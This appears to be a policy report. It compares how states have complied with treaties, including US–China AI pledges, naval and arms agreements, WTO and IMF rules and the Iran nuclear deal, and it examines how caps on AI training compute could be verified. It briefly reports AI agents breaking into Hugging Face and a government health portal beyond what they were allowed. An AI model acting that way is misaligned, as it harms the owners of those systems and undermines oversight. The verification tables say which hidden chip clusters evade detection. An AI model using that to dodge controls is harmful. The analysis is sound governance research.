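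In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, and both governments said afterwards that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan thought this mattered because it showed that the two countries could agree on anything about AI. The promise covered only the decision itself, so an army could still let software analyse radar warnings and recommend targets if a human made the final decision. That is narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it.

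The Lima statement probably constrained neither government, because no leader is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would also be very hard to check. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what software runs in a command bunker, and neither country would let the other inspect that software.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

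Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Then the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. The model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing that May, a senior American official said the White House wanted to start discussing an emergency channel.

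It is unclear what the leaders agreed about AI in Beijing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. But in July, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was ready to carry out the "important consensus" the two presidents had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Perhaps Washington regarded the exchange as a discussion rather than an agreement.

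Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and prepared a formal dialogue and a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents (JawaPos, *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis*, 2026). Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

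The White House said the United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that China confirmed the channel.

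The Chinese officials described a broader and friendlier project. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi says the two countries should draw on each other's strengths rather than guard against each other, which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI together, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Trump told reporters the leaders had spent little time on AI and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress. In Geneva, the Chinese had suspected the Americans of wanting to stop Chinese progress.

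The two governments differed even over what to call the technology. The White House said both had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing said it respected the American wording, but its state media kept writing "AI".

### What a warning channel would need

The incident channel would let one government quickly tell the other that an AI system had done something dangerous, which might prevent retaliation for an accident. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal. If an American agent entered a Chinese hospital's systems, officials in Beijing might reasonably assume the American government had attacked them.

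A government can warn others about an AI incident only if it knows the incident happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is too slow to prevent a crisis, and a report to California does not automatically reach Washington. Even a strict deadline helps only once the company knows what its systems have done. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

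The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo expects them to notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, suggests a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital being shut down by an accidental attack. A low threshold would give earlier warnings, but officials might miss the important ones among minor reports. If the threshold were high, the victim could learn of the attack before the warning came.

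Triolo thinks each side would also need technical staff dedicated to answering the other's calls, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Staffing is a concern because existing lines between the two countries have failed when relations were bad. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

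A warning also has to be believable, and a government that had attacked deliberately would have good reason to call it an accident. To convince the other side, the government giving the warning might have to share records of what the system did, which could reveal how it works and what it can do. Triolo says the channel's survival would depend on how the two countries protect such information. Inspection carries the same risk of exposure in Coe and Vaynman's model.

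In November, Bessent said that the two countries "are establishing" the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has publicly set a threshold or said who would staff the channel.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, in which a human must take part before a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might require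 only that a general approve the campaign.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report that compares the two versions, notes that Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

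Beijing has not publicly denied Bessent's account, and Xi may have said something close to it in private. But only one party has described the promise, and in two versions, so nobody has a standard for judging a breach. Both armed forces also have reasons to prefer the weaker version. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

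Trump's own statements that week were mixed. He rejected global regulation of AI in his remarks to the summit, but Frudd also reports him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", which he did not describe. Trump may have meant that he would accept rules he had negotiated with Xi but none from an international body. He also said he would reject any regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

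Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting remote access to them in data centres abroad, which the new rules restrict. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

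Bessent insisted that the competition over AI was separate from the understanding on military decisions. Chinese officials had rejected such a separation in Geneva, where chip controls dominated the discussion. In Shenzhen, Xi went ahead with the meeting and again called for cooperation on AI safety. He may now take the dangers more seriously, but he also wanted to protect a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so his restraint is weak evidence that he has changed his mind about AI.

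Nothing the two governments have agreed so far limits the training of AI models. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods comes closest, but it would still let each country train and release any model it liked. They had announced no further AI agreement by the end of November. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

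## What the cases share, and whether the type of government predicts compliance

In 1976 the Soviet government scrapped old missile launchers while building a secret germ-weapons industry. The Chinese government closed its last ordinary CFC plants early but also built disputed reactors in Pakistan. Within each country the form of government was the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. The table gives the answers to the four questions for each agreement and shows whether the political system changed while the agreement applied.

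| Agreement | What it limited | What others could see | What membership paid | When interests shifted | Political system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval limits, 1922–36 | Battleship and carrier tonnage, size of cruisers | Hulls, but not their weight | No new American bases in Guam or the Philippines | Kept the battleship limits, built overweight cruisers, then left by giving notice | Civilian cabinets lost power to the armed forces |
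| Soviet Union, missile agreements, 1972 | Launchers and missile defences | Nearly everything limited, by satellite | American restraint in return | Scrapped launchers, but built one illegal radar | Unchanged until the late 1980s |
| Soviet Union, germ-weapons ban, 1972 | A whole class of weapon | Almost nothing | Nothing that others could withdraw | Cheated from the start | Unchanged until the late 1980s; the cheating outlasted the first reforms |
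| China, nuclear rules, from 1984 | Nuclear and missile exports, nuclear tests | Reactors and larger explosions, but not small parts | Foreign reactors and relief from sanctions | Dropped projects in Iran, kept supplying Pakistan | Unchanged |
| China, ozone treaty, from 1991 | Making and using CFCs | The gases in the air | Money to convert factories, trade with members | Companies cheated; Beijing shut plants after foreigners found the gas | Unchanged |
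| China, WTO, from 2001 | Tariffs, quotas and import rules | Published measures, but not quiet subsidies | Secure export markets | Obeyed most rulings, expanded state support where the terms were vague | One party throughout, with more power for its leader after 2012 |
| China, cyber pledge, 2015 | State theft of trade secrets | Some break-ins, rarely their purpose | The United States held back sanctions | Theft fell before the pledge; restraint ended after relations worsened | Unchanged |
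| US and China, AI pledges, 2024–26 | Machine control of nuclear launches, perhaps of other military decisions | Nothing | Nothing specific | No test yet | Unchanged |

### Patterns and exceptions

States mostly kept limits on things that others could count or measure from outside, such as battleships, missile silos and published tariffs. They complied less with limits on the weight of cruisers or the purpose of laboratories. The exceptions are two projects built in plain view, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and China's reactors in Pakistan. Both governments probably expected little more than complaints.

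Benefits that others could withdraw also helped. China could have lost export markets in the WTO and foreign money under the ozone treaty, and it dropped its Iranian projects when American reactors were on offer. Japan is the exception. The freeze on American bases protected it until the treaty's last day, but the officers who had taken over the navy did not think this protection was worth accepting a lower naval ratio.

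Some Chinese ministries gained from the agreements. The commerce ministry used WTO rules against its rivals in Beijing, and the environment ministry ran the phase-out of CFCs. No Soviet agency had a comparable stake in the germ-weapons ban, while tens of thousands of people worked for the programme that broke it. But domestic support for an agreement can disappear quickly. Osumi removed the naval treaty's defenders from the Japanese navy within a few years, and China's reformers lost ground soon after 2003.

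States also complied more readily when cheating would have brought little strategic gain. China could stop making CFC-11 without becoming weaker than any rival. The pattern also fits Soviet missiles, even though no weapon mattered more to Moscow, because the launcher limits were close to what it had already built. Chinese foam makers are an exception. They cheated even though the savings were small, because the likely fine was small too.

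Eight agreements are too few to separate these causes, which tend to occur together. Negotiators prefer to limit things they can observe, and governments accept limits more easily where little is at stake. The last column also varies too little to test the effect of regime type. The cases show that an unreformed one-party state can keep a burdensome promise, but not whether an elected government would have kept more such promises. Testing that would require comparing many treaties and states.

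### Did states promise only what they already meant to do?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars of international law, made the best-known optimistic argument in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They held that states keep most of their treaties with very little enforcement. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, weak administration, or economic and social changes that the government cannot control. They therefore recommended clarifying the rules, helping states comply and making everyone's conduct more open. Punishment, they argued, is costly, and retaliation for a minor breach can start a long feud. Political scientists call this the managerial view.

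Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought the managerial school had drawn the wrong lesson from it. High compliance may mean only that the terms were easy, since governments choose which treaties to sign and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, and in a neighbouring one, which has not. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music.

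To allow for this, Downs and colleagues compare treaties by depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. Each would gain by raising its own tariff while the other keeps to the deal, and as the agreed cut grows, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the payoffs they chose, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even threatening to end it for ever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

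They find the same relationship in the history of arms control and trade. SALT II, like SALT I, required little, since it would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. When trade agreements became more demanding, governments strengthened enforcement. Before the WTO, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. The WTO made approval of rulings and retaliation almost automatic.

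Downs and colleagues treat the Washington Naval Treaty as a deep agreement with poor enforcement, and they list many violations. The battleship *Yamato* is a weak example because Japan laid it down in 1937, after the treaty had ended, although it was 95 per cent heavier than Japan announced. They also list two American aircraft carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which weighed about 36,000 tons each against a limit of 33,000. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection. Governments of both kinds stretched the tonnage rules.

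They are less convincing on the ozone treaty. They cite economists who thought the treaty recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make. That may be true of the first cuts in rich countries, but it does not fit China, whose use of CFCs was still growing when it joined.

The managerial view fits some of the cases well. Moscow and Washington settled the late scrapping of Soviet launchers in private within months. China's trouble with CFC-11 came partly from weak inspection, so monitoring equipment and advice were sensible remedies. But better wording or technical help would not have stopped Biopreparat. Consultation and help work when a government wants to comply, but it is harder to keep a limit in place once the government no longer does.

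### One IMF promise, two answers

Scholars have tried to measure how much compliance treaties cause, and the most instructive dispute concerns a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government short of dollars may bar importers from buying them to pay foreign suppliers. Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to impose such restrictions. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for those that had not.

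Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that acceptance still made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments after she allowed for growth, reserves and other measurable conditions. She thought governments complied because investors would lose confidence in a country that broke a formal promise.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the promise mostly identified countries that would have complied anyway. The IMF usually encourages members to accept Article VIII only after they have lifted most restrictions. Among countries that eventually accepted it, the share restricting payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before acceptance. Some of the reasons countries comply may be impossible to measure directly, such as a new finance minister's belief in open markets.

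Von Stein therefore modelled the decisions to accept the article and to restrict payments together, allowing their unmeasured causes to be related. She found that countries unusually likely to sign for unmeasured reasons were also unusually unlikely to restrict payments. Once she allowed for this, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing later. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the standard estimate to selection.

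Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. A government that means to comply may later be tempted not to, and a public promise gives it a reason to resist. They also argued that a government that lifts restrictions in order to sign is already responding to the treaty, so good behaviour before signature does not prove the treaty had no effect.

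Their statistical objection was that von Stein had changed several things at once. She had accounted differently for the time since a country's last restriction, and that choice alone explained most of the fall from Simmons's figure. When they removed only the allowance for selection from her model, the estimated effect in the first year rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points. They also found a technical fault that makes her estimates unreliable.

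They then tried to match each signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar record of restrictions and similar economic conditions, democracy and openness to trade. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

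That interval includes von Stein's 13 points, so the matched comparison does not rule out her estimate for the first year. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences, which were her original concern. The evidence suggests that treaties constrain states to some degree soon after signature, but the size of the effect is uncertain and its duration is unknown. Whether a treaty constrains or only screens matters most with a rising state. If it only screens, the other members learn from accession what a government wants today but have little protection when its interests change.

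Article VIII is also easier to enforce than most arms limits. Investors can see a payment restriction almost at once and move their money, and a country gains no military advantage by violating the article.

### The record of many treaties

Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined studies from many fields in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman writes that his team searched 11 databases and sorted through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of whether treaties had improved the outcomes they were meant to improve. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality evaluations.

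Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature under negotiators' control that showed potential to make treaties in other fields more effective. This supports Downs and colleagues more than the managerial school, although the team also found that effective treaties seemed to work more by changing norms and bringing governments into contact than through slow legal processes.

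These averages are a poor guide to any particular agreement. The ozone treaty is usually counted among the great successes of diplomacy, yet environmental treaties as a group did poorly. Statistical evaluation also works best when many countries join at different times and publish data, so it is poorly suited to an arms treaty between two rivals. The result for trade and finance does fit the cases, since members can usually see a breach and each has something to lose every year.

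### Elections, courts and new leaders

Research on regime type gives a less clear answer than the argument about audience costs suggests. Democracy hardly predicted which countries would accept Article VIII. Simmons and Hopkins estimated that a one-point increase on a standard democracy scale raised a country's chance of accepting it in a given year by about 5 per cent, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. This estimate covers the decision to make the commitment, not later compliance.

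In *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), Simmons found that countries with a stronger rule of law kept the IMF promise better. After she controlled for the rule of law, more democratic countries did no better and perhaps worse. Voters suffering in an economic crisis may want the restrictions that the treaty forbids. Political convergence might therefore affect compliance in opposite ways, depending on whether it means competitive elections or independent courts.

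Studies of military alliances also disagree. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that democracies were less likely to abandon their allies when war came. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch 2004) found the opposite, and argued that changing majorities make it hard for a democracy to follow a consistent policy.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined whether states were more likely to break an alliance before it was due to end when a new leader depended on different groups in society from the last one. They were more likely to do so in non-democracies, but the change of supporters made little difference in democracies, perhaps because legislatures, courts and permanent officials slow down changes of policy. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) reported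 a similar pattern for votes at the United Nations in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*.

On this reasoning, a one-party state whose next leader comes from the same party should be a steadier partner than a regime whose next ruler arrives by coup. Japan in the 1930s fits too, because its policy on naval limits changed when a different faction gained control. But democracies are not always as steady as the alliance data suggest. When the executive shifts to the left or right, it affects whether governments keep promises to open their capital markets. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after an election changed its president.

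### The deal with Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The agreement, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was a political commitment. President Obama never submitted it as a treaty to the Senate, where it would almost certainly have failed.

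Uranium for power stations needs only light enrichment, while a bomb usually needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. For 15 years, the deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. For ten years, Iran could enrich with only 5,060 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. It also stopped enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium.

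American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, or how long it would need to produce enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, from two or three months to at least a year.

IAEA inspectors monitored Iran's programme from uranium mines to enrichment halls. From January 2016 until the United States left the deal, they repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, and sent the excess abroad. The reports covered declared sites and places the agency had asked to see, so they could not prove that nothing was hidden elsewhere.

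President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal covered neither missiles nor Iran's support for armed groups. He also cited documents that Israel had taken from Tehran, though most of them concerned weapons research before 2004. He did not show that Iran had exceeded the limits on enrichment. The United States had elected a new president since the deal was made in 2015, while Iran still had the same constitution, the same supreme leader and the president whose government had negotiated the deal.

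This runs against the finding that democracies keep their commitments when leaders change. The form of the promise partly explains the discrepancy, since a president can abandon a political commitment without asking Congress. Senate approval might have made withdrawal harder but would not have guaranteed that the United States stayed. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty, and President Bush still withdrew from it with six months' notice.

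### After the American withdrawal

Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year while European governments tried to preserve the trade it had been promised. They failed because their companies feared American penalties. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. In February 2021 it ended the extra inspections, and that April it began enriching to 60 per cent. By 2023 American officials put its breakout time at about twelve days.

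The sequence suggests that the deal had constrained Iran. Iran had the skill to do much more between 2016 and 2018 but did so only after the benefits had gone. The later programme is not an exact measure of what Iran would have built without a deal, because Iran may have expanded it to gain leverage in negotiations or to respond to the sabotage of its plants.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency knew the amount because it was still visiting Iranian sites almost daily under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The visits ended when Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites that month.

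The order of events made inspection look more dangerous to Tehran. According to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

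Iran now says that what inspectors learn could help its enemies choose targets. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the United States has added to this suspicion by offering $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran's position matches Coe and Vaynman's account of why a state might refuse inspection, but a government hiding its uranium could take the same position. Outsiders cannot tell which explains the refusal. The IAEA cannot say where the 440 kilograms are, and it does not claim in its report that Iran has used them for weapons.

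Each side also blames the other for breaking earlier promises. Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in February that the 2018 American withdrawal from the nuclear deal "dealt a profound blow to trust". The Jewish Press' editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) quotes him but argues that Iran's duty to admit inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not depend on the 2015 deal. That is right, but the threat of attack and the loss of the promised trade have weakened Iran's reasons to honour that duty.

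The two governments signed a 14-point memorandum in June 2026, and the head of the IAEA expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported American officials as saying that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Washington could therefore restore the sanctions with a signature, but Iran would need months to enrich the uranium again. Iran had good reason to worry about this difference, because the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions in 2018.

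The inspections did not resume as expected. By mid-November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

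Vice President JD Vance called in October for "actions for actions, not promises", according to Geo News' *US VP Vance says Iran must cut enrichment to end war* (2026). On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer wanted an agreement, and that he was not seeking to change Iran's leadership but would not object if it changed, according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*. Iran's foreign ministry says it will not discuss the nuclear programme until the war and the American naval blockade end, according to India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*.

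## How a limit on AI training would be verified

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its kilograms of uranium, which inspectors could count. A limit on AI training also needs something inspectors can count. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations that adjust the values inside it, known as weights, until it performs well. The trained model is a computer file. From the outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks the same as one that is answering questions with an old one.

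### What governments could limit

Governments could limit how many AI chips a country has, what research its scientists may do, how large a training run may be, or how companies may use finished models. They would probably prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Most proposals start with computing power because it is the hardest part of AI training to hide. A better algorithm may fit on a few sheets of paper, but the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, plus electricity, cooling and a building for them. Researchers use one such chip, Nvidia's H100, as a unit for comparing AI hardware, and ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

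The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them set ceilings on training that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect verification of such a limit would not show that the limit prevents the danger.

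### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text built around the lowest of those ceilings. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The researchers accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

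| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance and uses only approved techniques; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. Like the Washington Naval Treaty, the draft would require its members to stop doing something they already do.

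The draft also controls chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared site open to inspectors. Members have 120 days to move their clusters into such sites and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity. They must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Factories that nobody can monitor must stop making AI chips. Declared sites are monitored continuously, and if the monitoring does not show what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

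Because better algorithms could make up for fewer chips, the draft restricts research into better AI chips, training spread across many places, and more efficient training of general-purpose models. It exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Each country would need an agency to police its own researchers. American and Chinese officials could also interview these researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

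An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates monitoring. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The consensus rule weakens the draft's inspections. If the United States suspects a secret site in China, it can request a challenge inspection, which would require China to open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block it. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints about germ weapons. A refusal would look suspicious, and both governments could still gather intelligence. But under the INF Treaty, American inspectors needed no such approval once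 they had named a listed site.

The draft is also inconsistent about protecting secrets. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must show the technical body all its training code and data, under rules against copying. But another article requires that body to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. An American company is unlikely to willingly show its code to an agency that may have to forward it to the Chinese government.

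### Why sixteen chips matter

In theory an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. In practice chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose each achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

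A thousand chips would finish in a month, and sixteen would need about five years. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use less precise but faster arithmetic and run at half their theoretical speed, so they get two years for sixteen chips. The table applies both speeds to larger clusters and includes Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of how those clusters look.

| H100 chips | Time at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second | Time at the draft's speed | What an outsider might see |
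|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 10 months | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Large cooling equipment beside a fairly small building |

If the draft ignored clusters of 100 chips, a government could complete a banned training run in under a year inside a shipping container. With a limit of 16 chips, an evader would need years, or would have to link many clusters together, which the draft also forbids. But the low limit greatly increases the number of sites to find. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

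A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, which two of the other proposals use, would be much easier to police because even 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to reach it. But it would also permit models trained with a thousand times as much computation as the lower ceiling allows.

### Ten ways of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. They treat satellite images as a supplement.

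The scheme is meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. At the speed used above, 5,000 chips running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times the MIRI ceiling. The scheme may therefore be too coarse to verify compliance with the MIRI draft.

| Method | What it could reveal to a rival | What it cannot see | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Little, since the sites are already visible | Small sites, or what the chips are doing | In use for large sites |
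| Electricity records | Other heavy users, including military ones | Small loads, or sites with their own generators | Needs help from power companies |
| Chip registers and factory monitoring | Who owns how many chips | Smuggled chips and older ones missing from the register | Basic methods exist |
| On-site inspection | Layout, staff, equipment and perhaps code | Undeclared sites, or calculations without instruments | Could begin at once |
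| Security features in chips | Potentially everything the chip runs | Chips without the features, or with compromised ones | Needs years of development |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that never crosses the tapped cables | At the design stage |
| Power sensors | When a site is busy and with what kind of work | What a model is for | Tested on single chips and in simulation |
| Re-running declared work | Code, data and methods | Work that nobody declared | Needs computers that both sides trust |
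| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know, including unrelated secrets | Projects with few and loyal staff | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | The spying methods, if a government shares its evidence | Whatever the target hides well | In use |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They added that giving inspectors wide access could often make up for missing technology. But wide access is what closed governments have most often refused, so this may ease the technical problem more than the diplomatic one.

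### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can reliably find at about 10,000 H100s. They rely on one open experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling, because removing 10 megawatts of heat requires equipment such as cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have such equipment.

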